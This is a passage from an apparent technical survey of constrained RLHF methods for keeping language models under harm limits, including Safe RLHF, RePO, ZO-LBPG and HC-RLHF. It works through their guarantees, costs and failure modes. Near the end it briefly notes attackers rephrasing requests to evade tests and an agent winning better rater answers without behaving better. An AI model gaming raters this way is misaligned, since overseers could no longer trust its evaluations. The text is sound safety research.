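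Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the responses also became more helpful. These gains can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round added new human answers and, from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful responses. A separate test, which isolates the multiplier better, compared the method with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100. Using very low or very high penalties sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate penalties, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the adjustable penalty did.

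All of this training relied on the learned costs. Over the three rounds, the cost models matched 85% to 96% of the crowdworkers' harm labels on test data, and 74% to 76% of their harmlessness rankings. Chittepu and colleagues point out that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the limit on learned cost.

Later methods solve the same problem differently. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its response.

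### Why an adjustable penalty overshoots

Suppose the vacuuming robot can change only its speed. Its reward equals its speed, it bumps into furniture as many times per episode as its speed on average, and the limit is 5 bumps. In each round, the program changes the speed by $1-\lambda$, since each unit of speed brings 1 point of reward and $\lambda$ points of penalty. It then changes $\lambda$ by a quarter of the number of bumps above or below 5, but never lets it fall below zero. The robot starts at a speed of 3 with no penalty:

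| Round | Average bumps | Multiplier after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 2.02 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 3.0 | 0.91 |
| 14 | 4.6 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 0.14 |

The penalty starts to rise only after the robot has broken the limit, and it stays too low to slow the robot down until round 6. By the time the robot is back below 5 bumps, the penalty is so high that the robot slows down much more than it needs to. Then the penalty drops to zero and the cycle repeats.

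The robot breaks the limit in half of rounds 3 to 14 but averages 4.99 bumps over them. The average is close to the limit because the multiplier rises by a quarter of every excess and falls by a quarter of every shortfall, so once it has returned to zero, the excesses and shortfalls must have nearly cancelled. An adjustable penalty is therefore good at meeting a limit on average over training, but no similar argument shows that it will meet the limit in each round.

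### A proof without a reward model

Liu and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm and proved that it converges. The algorithm avoids errors from fitted reward and cost models by computing scores directly from the comparisons and safety labels, using the inverse of the link function.

Training of this kind is *primal-dual*: the primal step changes the policy, and the dual step changes the multiplier. With $V_r$ for helpfulness, $V_g$ for harmlessness and $b$ for the required minimum, the objective is

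$$V_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(V_g(\pi) - b\big).$$

The dual step lowers $\lambda$ in proportion to the constraint margin, $V_g - b$, estimated from the safety labels. A negative estimate therefore raises $\lambda$.

Liu and colleagues give two versions of the primal step. One estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the outcome is if the agent takes that action once and otherwise follows its current policy. The other changes the whole policy slightly in a random direction, and people compare the results. This is a *zeroth-order* method, meaning that it uses the values of nearby policies to find which way to move, without a formula for the slope.

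Both versions converge globally, so they approach the best feasible policy and cannot get stuck at one that is only better than similar policies. The rates are polynomial in the number of updates, the length of the trajectories and the number of human answers, so making the error ten times smaller requires multiplying each of these by at most a fixed power of ten. The trajectories people compare can also vary in length from one update to the next, which suits conversations with no set end.

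The proof needs some policy with a margin of at least $\xi > 0$, an assumption known as the *Slater condition*. The learner doesn't have to know that policy, but it does use $\xi$ to cap the multiplier at

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.85$ and $\xi = 0.262$, the cap is about 51. If the best possible margin were ten times smaller, the cap would be ten times higher, and the penalty could vary over a much wider range.

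The proof also requires the policy to be a table with a separate entry for every state and action. That is realistic for a small grid, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-piece responses, so its developers have to use a neural network, which the proof doesn't cover.

### When harmless responses offset harmful ones

Peng and colleagues built their rectified cost, $\max(C,0)$, into a training method called *Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO), so that very harmless responses cannot make up for harmful ones. RePO sorts each batch of responses by the sign of the learned cost. Responses with a cost of zero or less train the policy on reward alone. The others train it on

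$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\big(\text{reward} - \lambda\cdot\text{cost}\big).$$

At $\lambda = 4$, reward has a weight of 0.2 for these responses and cost a weight of 0.8.

In the example with costs of −10 and +5, an ordinary multiplier falls towards zero, so training optimises helpfulness for both prompts, including the one with the harmful response. RePO keeps penalising that response however harmless the other one is. In tests with Alpaca-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, RePO improved safety more than strong methods based on the average did. It also reduced unsafe responses from a model that already met the average limit.

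Peng and colleagues prove that the optimisation problem with their formula is equivalent to one that requires every response to be safe, but this doesn't guarantee that RePO finds the solution. The other proofs depend on the Slater condition and an upper cap on the multiplier. Neither holds here, because $\max(C,0)$ is never negative and so no policy can get below a limit of zero. Even one unsafe response in a million keeps pushing the multiplier up, and no safe response can bring it down.

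RePO also relies on the cost model to sort the responses. If the model gives a harmful response a cost of −0.1, that response trains the policy on helpfulness alone.

### A barrier instead of a multiplier

Chen and colleagues keep the limit on the average but want every policy that the agent runs to meet it. Their method is *Zeroth-Order Log-Barrier Policy Gradient*, or ZO-LBPG. It replaces the multiplier with a term that grows steep near the limit:

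$$B(\theta) = V_r(\theta) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\big(V_{g_i}(\theta)-b_i\big).$$

There are $m$ limits, and $\eta$ is a small number that the designer chooses. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin shrinks to zero, so the maximum always lies inside the limits. For small changes to the policy, the barrier works like a penalty of

$$\frac{\eta}{\text{margin}},$$

which depends only on where the policy is now and not on how often it has broken the limit before. With $\eta = 0.05$, the robot at a speed of 4 has a margin of 1 and a penalty of 0.05 per bump. At 4.9 the penalty is 0.5, and at 4.95 it reaches 1 and cancels the reward for going faster. The robot settles there and gives up 0.05 points to stay clear of the limit.

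This works only if the program has an accurate estimate of the margin and doesn't cross the barrier in a single step. Both conditions are hard to meet with binary feedback, particularly since a small error in estimating a small margin changes the penalty a lot. If the true margin is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.04, the penalty is half as large as it should be.

ZO-LBPG therefore uses a cautious estimate of the margin. In each update, it samples $N_c$ trajectories from the current policy and asks $M_c$ people to label each one for every limit. It converts the labels into scores, averages them and subtracts an allowance for error, $w_c$, to get a *lower confidence bound* on the margin. If the allowance is large enough, the true margin is at least as large as this bound, so the penalty is never too weak.

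Next it has to find out which changes to the policy help. It draws $N$ random directions $v_n$, alters the policy by a small distance $\mu$ in each, and has people compare a trajectory from each altered policy with one from the current policy. With $k$ trainable parameters and an estimated score difference $\hat x_n$ for each pair, the estimated slope is

$$\hat h = \frac{k}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat x_n\, v_n .$$

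The estimate shifts towards a direction that improves the score and away from one that worsens it. Each pair has its own direction. If all pairs shared one, more answers would make the estimated slope along it more precise but would give no information about other directions, so the program could not certify that a particular update was safe.

The two trajectories of each pair also use the same random numbers. Two responses from a single policy usually differ by chance, and this difference can be far larger than the effect of a small change in the policy. With shared random numbers, the responses are identical until the change makes the model choose a different word piece. If the change affects 0.1% of choices, two responses of 128 word pieces are identical 88% of the time. In the remaining pairs, any difference comes from the change.

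The last part is a limit on the step. Let $\alpha$ be the lower bound on a margin, $\beta$ an upper bound on how fast the margin changes in the chosen direction, and $M$ a bound on how sharply that rate can itself change. ZO-LBPG moves the policy by at most

$$u = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{M\alpha}+2\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $M = 0.5$, $u$ is 0.39. The margin can then fall by at most $\beta u + M u^2/2 \approx 0.08$, leaving at least 0.12. In general, no step reduces a margin by more than half.

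### What Theorem 4.2 promises

Halving is not enough by itself, because ten halvings in a row would leave less than a thousandth of the margin. Chen and colleagues also have to show that the barrier pushes the policy back before this happens. Their Theorem 4.2 states that, with probability at least $1-T\delta$ over $T$ updates, every updated policy has margins of at least $c\,\eta$ and every altered policy has margins of at least $c\,\eta/2$, where

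$$c = \frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{\ell}{18\,m\,L_V}\right)^{m}.$$

Here $L_V$ is the fastest rate at which any margin can change, and $\ell$ is the slowest rate at which the policy can get away from a limit that it has come close to. Even in the best case, where $\ell$ equals $L_V$, the guaranteed margin shrinks very quickly as the designer adds limits. For $\eta = 0.05$ it is:

| Number of limits | Guaranteed margin |
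|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.00006 |
| 3 | 0.0000005 |
| 5 | 0.00000000001 |

The decline is slightly faster than exponential because $m$ also appears inside the brackets. A policy with a tiny positive margin is still feasible, but the proof requires estimates precise enough to detect that margin. For the paper's simulation with three limits, the formulas require an error below about $10^{-16}$. Under the proven error bounds, achieving this precision would take more than $10^{38}$ trajectories per update.

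### The premises

**A feasible start.** The designer must already have a policy that stays below every limit by a known margin. This is stricter than the Slater condition, which only requires that a suitable policy exist. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a fine-tuned language model. A developer who began with Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful responses to more than half of the prompts in *Safe RLHF*'s evaluation, might first have to make it safe by some other method. The theorem doesn't cover that stage, during which people would also see harmful responses.

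**Known smoothness constants.** If the true value of $M$ in the example above were 5 instead of 0.5, the step of 0.39 could lower the margin by 0.41, taking a margin of 0.2 to −0.21 in a single update. More human answers would not prevent this, because the estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both correct. The paper derives a valid $M$ from the shape of the policy, but nobody knows how to calculate a useful one for a neural network.

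**Known link functions.** An error in the link function for safety labels shifts the limit. If lenient evaluators call a trajectory 0.3 below the required minimum "safe" half the time, a policy with a true margin of −0.1 will appear to have a margin of +0.2. The barrier then keeps the policy below the real minimum.

The theorem requires that whenever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change to the policy improves all of those margins at once, at a rate of at least $\ell$. Suppose the robot must go slower than 5 to avoid damaging the furniture and faster than 4.9 to finish before its battery runs out. At 4.95 both margins are 0.05, and any change of speed worsens one of them. The theorem can still apply if "close" is defined as within some distance smaller than 0.05, but $\eta$ can't be larger than that distance, and a smaller $\eta$ requires many more answers.

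A policy can also be trapped when there is only one limit. Every small change may make its responses more harmful and so reduce its margin, even if a very different policy would be much safer. The premise rules out such traps near the limit. A designer might be able to check the premise for a table with a few states, but not for a language model.

The proof that ZO-LBPG also finds a nearly optimal policy needs additional premises. One is that the parameters' influence on the policy's choices stays above a fixed minimum for all parameter values. The *softmax* policies in the paper's simulation don't satisfy this premise. They turn a table of numbers into probabilities, and when one action already has a probability of almost 1, changing its number has almost no effect. The premise can hold for them only if training keeps the probabilities away from such extremes. The safety theorem doesn't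 use this premise.

### The simulation with three limits

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with the zeroth-order version of the primal-dual method. The simulated world has 6 states, 3 actions and 3 limits, and its most rewarding policy breaks all 3 limits. The best feasible policy has a reward of 5.31. Both methods started from a policy that picks actions at random, which is feasible and has a reward of 3.87. Each method made 2,000 updates in each of ten runs. The low-noise setting had 64 simulated evaluators per question, and the high-noise setting had 8.

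| Method | Noise | Policies over a limit | Worst margin | Worst margin of an altered policy | Final reward shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | low | 0% | +0.081 | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | high | 0% | +0.127 | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | low | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | high | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

Like the robot in the speed example, the primal-dual policies had an average margin close to zero in the second half of training, as the theory predicts, and about two thirds of them broke a limit. They also earned far more reward than the ZO-LBPG policies. With low noise, the primal-dual method gained 94% of the reward available between the starting policy and the best feasible one, while ZO-LBPG gained 60%. With high noise, ZO-LBPG gained only 35% because wider error allowances force it to take smaller steps.

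The figure of two thirds depends partly on tuning. Chen and colleagues tried four settings for the primal-dual method and chose the one that came closest to meeting the limits on average. Across the four settings, the share of policies that broke a limit ranged from 33% to 83%. Training with a required minimum of 3.2 instead of 3 would have been a simpler remedy and a useful comparison, but the paper reports no such run. In the low-noise runs, no primal-dual policy or altered copy was more than 0.192 below a limit, so the stricter minimum might have kept nearly all of them within the real limits, though with somewhat less reward and no guarantee.

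Sharing random numbers within each pair mattered less than the theory might suggest. Without sharing, ZO-LBPG's shortfall rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but its policies remained feasible. Doubling the number of pairs lowered the shortfall to 0.48. The primal-dual method hardly benefited from shared random numbers because its violations come from swings in the multiplier.

### Did the theorem apply to the experiments?

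The program measured the spread of the scores in each batch and multiplied the standard error by about 2.5, instead of using the error allowances from the proof. This is sensible statistical practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

Using the proven allowances would have stopped the experiment. For 2,048 trajectories with 64 answers each, the formula gives an allowance of about 1,270, but no margin in this world can exceed 3.7. Nearly all of that allowance comes from the loose bound on the bias.

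The program did not use the proven smoothness constants either. For softmax policies in this world, the paper's formula gives $M \approx 111$, but the program used 0.5. Chen and colleagues got 0.5 by measuring the curvature along their runs and multiplying the largest value by five, which they could do because they had built the world and knew its hidden rewards. Someone with only human answers would have to choose $M$ before training and could not check it this way.

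Finally, $\delta$ is set to 0.05 for each of 2,000 updates, so the theorem's probability bound, $1-T\delta$, is −99. In the language-model experiment it is −29. A negative bound guarantees nothing, so the absence of violations is good evidence that the barrier, cautious margins and limited steps work in practice, but little evidence about whether the theorem's constants could ever be useful.

### The language-model experiment

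The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and one limit on harm. The model's weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted only eight parameters in a small add-on, because the zeroth-order estimate becomes noisier as the number of trained parameters grows.

To choose what those eight numbers would control, Chen and colleagues used existing labelled responses to work out how the model's internal activity differs between safe and unsafe responses, and between more and less helpful ones. Four of the numbers move the activity along the safety direction in different parts of the model, and the other four move it along the helpfulness direction. The safety numbers therefore gave training a way to move back from the limit, which the theorem has to assume exists. Chen and colleagues had first tried directions taken from the model's weights alone, but these barely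 changed average helpfulness or harmlessness, even when almost every response changed. They set the safety numbers and the required minimum so that training began with a margin of 0.89.

The experiment used simulated feedback instead of people. The reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF* scored each response on a scale from 0 to 5, and the program used the Bradley–Terry formula to generate 256 random answers per question. The assumed link function was therefore exactly right, and "true" harm meant harm according to that learned cost model.

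| Method | Policies over the limit | Worst estimated margin | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.512 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness only | 91.7% | −1.029 | 3.52 |

Helpfulness started at 2.39, so ZO-LBPG achieved about two thirds of the primal-dual method's improvement. Some of the primal-dual method's lead came from policies that exceeded the limit, but its policies that stayed within the limit still averaged 2.86. A developer who trains privately and releases only a policy that passes a check might reasonably prefer the primal-dual method's 2.86 to ZO-LBPG's 2.74.

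These margins are estimates with a standard error of about 0.05. Given that error, 31.3% of the primal-dual policies were clearly over the limit and the remaining 12.2% were too close to it to judge. ZO-LBPG's worst margin, +0.025, was only half a standard error above zero, so a slight violation among its 900 or so policies would not be surprising. The claim that none of its altered policies was infeasible has even less support, because each altered policy produced a single response and the paper tested only the average over all the altered policies in an update. A few of them could have broken the limit without changing that average much.

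### The price in human answers

To come within about $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, ZO-LBPG needs a number of human answers that grows, up to logarithmic factors, like

$$\varepsilon^{-8} + k^5\,\varepsilon^{-7}.$$

The power of 8 comes from multiplying three quantities. The number of updates grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the number of labelled trajectories per update like $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and the number of people who label each trajectory like $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the first term by $2^8 = 256$. An earlier method that uses direct numerical readings of reward and harm needs about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ trajectories, so the last factor comes from using one-bit answers instead.

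Chen and colleagues emphasise that the first term doesn't depend on $k$, the number of parameters. But ignoring constants, the second term is larger until $\varepsilon$ falls below $1/k^5$, which is 1 in 32,768 for eight parameters and 1 in $10^{45}$ for a network with a billion adjustable weights. Above that threshold, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of answers needed by 128, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 32.

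Adding limits increases the $\varepsilon^{-8}$ term even more, because its constant contains $m^{12}/c^6$. Going from one limit to three raises this factor by about $10^{29}$, even in the best case.

The experiments show what a run costs with practical settings. Each update of the language model used 1,024 labelled responses and 512 pairs, and evaluators compared each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. With 256 answers per question, 300 updates took

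$$300\times\big(1024\times 256 + 2\times 512\times 256\big) \approx 157\text{ million}$$

answers, to tune eight numbers under one limit. At 4 seconds each, about what contractors needed for short video clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, this is 175,000 hours, or roughly 87 people working full-time for a year. The computing was cheap by comparison, at about ten hours on one graphics processor. A low-noise run of the small simulation took 1.3 billion answers.

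The high-noise runs needed about 41 million answers, 32 times fewer, and still kept every policy within the limits, but they earned less reward. A designer who mainly wants to avoid violations and can accept slow progress may therefore need far fewer answers, although 41 million is still too many for human evaluators. An AI judge could answer that many questions, but the limit would then apply to harm as the AI assesses it.

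### Harmful responses from a feasible policy

All these methods limit an average, and in the language-model experiment we can work out how much that allows. Chen and colleagues convert a cost $C$ from the learned model into a harmlessness score of

$$\frac{5}{1+e^{(C+2)/3}}.$$

The cost model starts to classify a response as harmful at a cost of zero, which corresponds to a harmlessness score of 1.70. The required average score is 2.25, and ZO-LBPG settled at about 2.42. If harmless responses scored 3.3 and harmful ones 1.0, a policy with that average would give harmful responses 38% of the time. The share could reach 78% if harmless responses scored the full 5 points and harmful ones just under 1.70. The paper reports average harmlessness but not the share of harmful responses, so the actual share could be much lower. Every policy in the run could still have met the required average with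 any of these shares.

A designer could raise the required average, though a few very harmless responses could still offset a harmful one. The designer could also combine the barrier with the rectified cost of Peng and colleagues and allow a small average of, say, 0.1 instead of zero. Some policies would then have the positive margin the barrier needs, but the tolerance would still permit an occasional harmful response. Evaluators would have to label both trajectories in each pair, because a comparison shows only how far apart they are, not which of them exceed the limit. This need not increase the number of answers, since a label on the altered trajectory could replace the harmlessness comparison.

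## Testing a finished policy on fresh labels

The barrier method's safety theorem needs smoothness constants that nobody can calculate for a large network. If only the released policy has to be safe, a designer can get a guarantee much more simply by freezing the policy, running it on new cases, having people label each one "safe" or "unsafe", and counting the failures. This works for any policy, however it was trained, and needs neither a link function nor a set of candidate rules. But it offers no protection during training, and in a real house the robot may fall down the stairs during the test.

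### Counting failures

For the vacuuming robot, a case is one whole episode. For a language model, it is one prompt with the model's response. Let $p$ be the unknown share of cases that go wrong. If the cases are independent, all $n$ of them turn out safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean result would have a probability of only $\delta$:

$$p_{\max} = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

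At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so a run of 300 safe cases gives an upper bound of about 1%. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million safe cases, which is about a fiftieth of the 157 million answers that Chen and colleagues' method used to tune eight numbers.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good policies. The designer can allow a few, provided that she fixes the number in advance and labels more cases:

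| Failures allowed | Cases needed for a 1% bound | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to published test results. If a developer reports 5 harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.05%. If the developer picked prompts that tend to provoke harmful responses, the bound applies to prompts of that kind, not to ordinary use.

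The 95% describes the test rather than any policy that passes it. A policy that fails in more than 1% of cases has less than a 5% chance of passing. But if all of a laboratory's policies fail slightly more often than that, about one in 20 will still pass, and every one that passes will be over the limit. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), calling a policy safe in this sense states a belief based on the data, not a fact about the policy.

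*Conformal* guarantees, in their usual form, instead average over all the test sets the designer might have drawn. For the 300-case test, the chance that a policy passes and then fails its very next case is at most about 1 in 800, whatever its failure rate. This is because a policy with a high failure rate is unlikely to pass the test, and one with a low failure rate is unlikely to fail the next case. But the bound does not apply to a policy that is already known to have passed, which may fail much more often. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) concludes that neither type of guarantee is strictly better. High-probability bounds are more conservative but protect against the worst outcomes.

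A limit on the failure rate, unlike a limit on average harm, does not let very harmless responses make up for harmful ones. However, it treats all failures alike, so a scuffed skirting board counts as much as a fall down the stairs unless people label the two separately.

### Training a policy to pass

Chittepu and colleagues build a final test into the training procedure itself. Their method, HC-RLHF, tests the average learned cost instead of counting failures. It belongs to the *Seldonian* family of algorithms, which must meet a limit with a probability the user chooses and may decline to return any solution. It works in three steps:

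1. The program splits its prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains a policy on the first set with an adjustable penalty, much as *Safe RLHF* does, but under a stricter limit than the real one.
3. The finished policy answers the prompts in the second set, and the cost model scores the responses. If an upper bound on the average cost is within the limit, the program returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

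For $m$ test responses with average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the policy passes if

$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit and $t$ comes from *Student's t-distribution*, the standard tool for estimating an average from a sample. With 4,000 responses and $\delta = 0.1$, the numbers used in the main experiments, the allowance for error is 0.02 standard deviations. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, a policy with an average of −0.3 passes a limit of zero and one with an average of −0.1 does not.

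Training demands a much larger margin. It adds the following number of standard deviations to the average cost:

$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m},$$

where $B$ is the number of responses in a training batch. For a batch of 128, $K$ is about 0.5, or 25 times what the test requires. Some excess is necessary because the program measures the policy on the same training prompts again and again. A policy that does well on those prompts may owe part of its low cost to luck, which will not carry over to the test set. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness in practice.

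The printed algorithm is wrong when the limit $\tau$ is not zero, because it compares the upper bound on the cost with zero instead of with $\tau$. With a limit of −12, for example, it would pass a policy whose average cost is −5. Subtracting $\tau$ from every score first fixes both the test and the proof.

### What the experiments establish

Chittepu and colleagues trained three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran the whole procedure 30 times with the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B. Each run used 1,000 resampled data points, with $\delta = 0.1$ and a limit of zero. All 30 policies passed the test, and all 30 met the limit on a large separate dataset.

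By the counting rule above, 30 successes give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the procedure's failure rate, just under the promised 10%. Even that bound is optimistic, because the resampled datasets overlap. The result is good evidence for the stricter limit during training, but it doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe policy, because training never produced one.

A second experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. The average cost had to stay below five increasingly strict limits:

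| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | met | met | met | broken | broken |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Each entry comes from a single run. The difference is unsurprising because *Safe RLHF* targets the limit itself, while HC-RLHF targets a point well inside it. The paper reports no run in which *Safe RLHF* used a safety buffer as wide as HC-RLHF's.

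The stricter limit did not make the policies less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini rated the HC-RLHF version of Llama more helpful than the *Safe RLHF* version 55 times and less helpful 30 times. It rated the HC-RLHF version more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times, a difference close to what chance alone could produce.

### What a passed test covers

The test limits only an average learned cost, so a policy can pass it and still give harmful responses. The cost model itself classified between 1% and 3% of the HC-RLHF policies' responses as harmful.

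A designer could instead have people label the 4,000 test responses. If they called 80 of them harmful, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.4%. At 30 seconds per response, the labelling would take 33 hours. The cost model would still guide the training, but its errors could no longer invalidate the certificate.

The theorem also assumes that the average of the test scores follows a normal distribution. This is a good approximation with thousands of scores of moderate size, but it breaks down when a small share of the cases causes most of the harm. Suppose a robot saves its owner 10 cents per episode but causes $2,000 of damage in one episode out of 10,000. Its average cost is 10 cents per episode, which exceeds a limit of zero. But there is a 67% chance that 4,000 test episodes contain no accident. The measured cost is then −$0.10 in every episode and the robot passes,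 even though the chance of such an error was supposed to be 10%.

For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* calls methods that rely on a t-test only "semi-safe". Chittepu and colleagues offer *Hoeffding's inequality* as an alternative, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution but requires known lowest and highest possible scores, $a$ and $b$. The allowance for error becomes

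$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For the robot this is about $34, so the robot rightly fails the test. But good policies also fail more often. If costs lie between −20 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the allowance is 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t-test. Counting failures avoids this choice, because the formula for counts is exact at any sample size.

### When the answer is "No Solution Found"

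Under the theorem, "No Solution Found" is a safe outcome, so a program that never returned a policy would satisfy it. The guarantee therefore means little unless we also know how often the procedure returns a useful policy. It did so in all 30 runs above.

If no policy is certified, Chittepu and colleagues leave the next step to the practitioner, who might go back to the base model. But that model has not passed the test either, and it may be more harmful than the policy that failed. Returning no policy is safe only if the developer can deploy nothing or has a fallback that has passed its own test. SABRE also has a fallback, a policy already known to be safe, but needs it from the first step.

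According to *Conformal Policy Control*, Seldonian algorithms can certify the solutions they return but cannot regulate a policy that a third party has already trained. We can still accept or reject such a policy by counting its failures, but counting cannot make a rejected policy safer.

### Why "no worse than before" is not a limit

Tse and colleagues' method, POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement), uses only comparisons and limits the chance of returning a policy worse than the initial one to $\delta$.

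Counting which policy wins more comparisons is not enough to show which has the higher average reward. Suppose a new policy is 1 point better than the old one in 70% of cases and 4 points worse in the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the new policy about 52% of the time, although its average reward is 0.5 points lower. A guarantee about the true reward therefore requires an assumption, such as a link function, about how people's answers depend on the *size* of the difference in reward. Tse and colleagues report that POSTPI reliably met its guarantee in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, whereas they consider the risk of getting a poor policy from conventional RLHF unacceptably high.

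The earlier method of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, lets the user set a minimum performance level and returns a policy below it with probability at most $\delta$. With POSTPI, the minimum is the initial policy's performance, even if that policy is dangerous. POSTPI's guarantee also doesn't limit how much worse the new policy can be in the failures that $\delta$ allows.

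A relative limit can at least apply to harm instead of overall performance. In a medical example from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), the algorithm must ensure that dangerously low blood sugar does not become more common, with $\delta = 0.05$, and otherwise maximises its reward. Good results elsewhere then cannot offset extra harm, but a patient whose current treatment often causes low blood sugar may see no improvement.

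A designer could turn such a relative limit into an absolute one by testing the initial policy. If a test on 300 labelled cases bounds its failure rate at 1%, and a second procedure shows that the new policy fails no more often, then the new policy's failure rate is also below 1%. With a 5% chance of error in each step, the combined confidence is 90%. Testing the new policy directly on 300 labelled cases would be easier and give 95% confidence.

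### Cases unlike those in the test

The formula for $p_{\max}$ treats every case as an independent draw. Three hundred steps from six episodes don't count as 300 independent cases, because a robot that starts an episode badly may stay in trouble until the end. Similarly, if the 300 prompts are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a question alike, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is 9.5% rather than 1%. The bound also covers only the conditions tested, so 300 tests of a robot in one house give a bound for that house alone.

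The test cases also have to come from the same source as the cases the policy will handle in use. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption for HC-RLHF and name ways it can fail, such as users rephrasing harmful requests to avoid detection. Suppose a model fails on 20% of requests rephrased in a certain way, and these requests make up 0.5% of the test. They add only 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate. If such requests become popular and make up half of all requests in use, they add 10 points.

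If no type of case becomes more than $r$ times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate is at most $r$ times as high, so a 1% bound becomes 3% if no type more than triples. An attacker who searches for prompts on which the model fails can make those prompts thousands of times as common, which makes the bound useless. The designer would have to include the attacker in the test, and even then the result would hold only for attackers of similar skill.

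### Labels that miss harm

If raters miss one harmful case in five, at random, a clean result on 300 cases bounds $0.8\,p$ at 1%, and so bounds $p$ at 1.25%. A designer who knows the miss rate can bring the bound back to 1% with about 373 clean cases instead of 299.

The certificate covers only the kinds of harm that raters look for and can see. If no rater recognises leaked private data, a model that leaks some in a third of its responses can pass with no recorded failures, and testing 3 million more cases would not change that. The robot's owner has the same problem if she checks each episode for falls and bumps but never inspects the electrical cords behind the sofa.

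False alarms can make a safe policy fail the test. If raters wrongly flag 1% of safe cases, even a perfect policy has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without a recorded failure. A second rater could review the flagged cases, but each real failure she wrongly clears adds to the miss rate.

### Testing again after a failure

A developer whose policy fails the test will usually fix the problem and try again. If she reuses the same 300 cases, the bound no longer holds. She may have trained the new version on the cases the old one failed, so it can pass all 300 while failing just as often elsewhere. Adjusting the training settings after seeing the result has a similar effect, because the test data then influence the policy even if it never trains on them. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* requires a safety guarantee to hold no matter how anyone tunes these settings,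 which is possible only if the test data aren't used for tuning.

Testing more policies raises the chance that one passes by luck, even if each is tested on fresh cases. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. If a developer tries 20 such policies, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Thomas and colleagues addressed this question because they also run their method repeatedly to get a series of improvements. Their paper misprinted the bound on the chance of accepting a bad policy within $k$ rounds as $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected it to $\min(1, k\delta)$. For 20 rounds with $\delta = 0.05$, this raises the bound from 10% to 100%, which is no guarantee at all. If the rounds were independent, the slightly better bound $1-(1-\delta)^k$ would hold,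 but Thomas notes that nobody has shown that it applies here, since the rounds share training data.

The developer can keep the overall risk of error below 5%, however many tests she runs, by dividing that risk among them in advance. She might allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first test, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous allowance on each later one. For a 1% bound with no failures allowed, the first test then needs about 370 fresh cases, and each later test needs about 70 more than the one before.

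## Whether people's answers fit the assumed model

A test on fresh cases needs no link function, but it still takes people's labels as correct. The training theorems assume more. Between them, they require that:

- a known link function turns each hidden score into the probability of an answer (or, for SABRE, that every answer is correct);
- raters make their errors independently of one another;
- all raters apply the same standard of safety;
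- raters see everything that affects the right answer;
- the agent can't win better answers except by behaving better.

Some departures from the listed assumptions only slow training or make the agent too cautious. Others move the safety limit without leaving any sign in the data.

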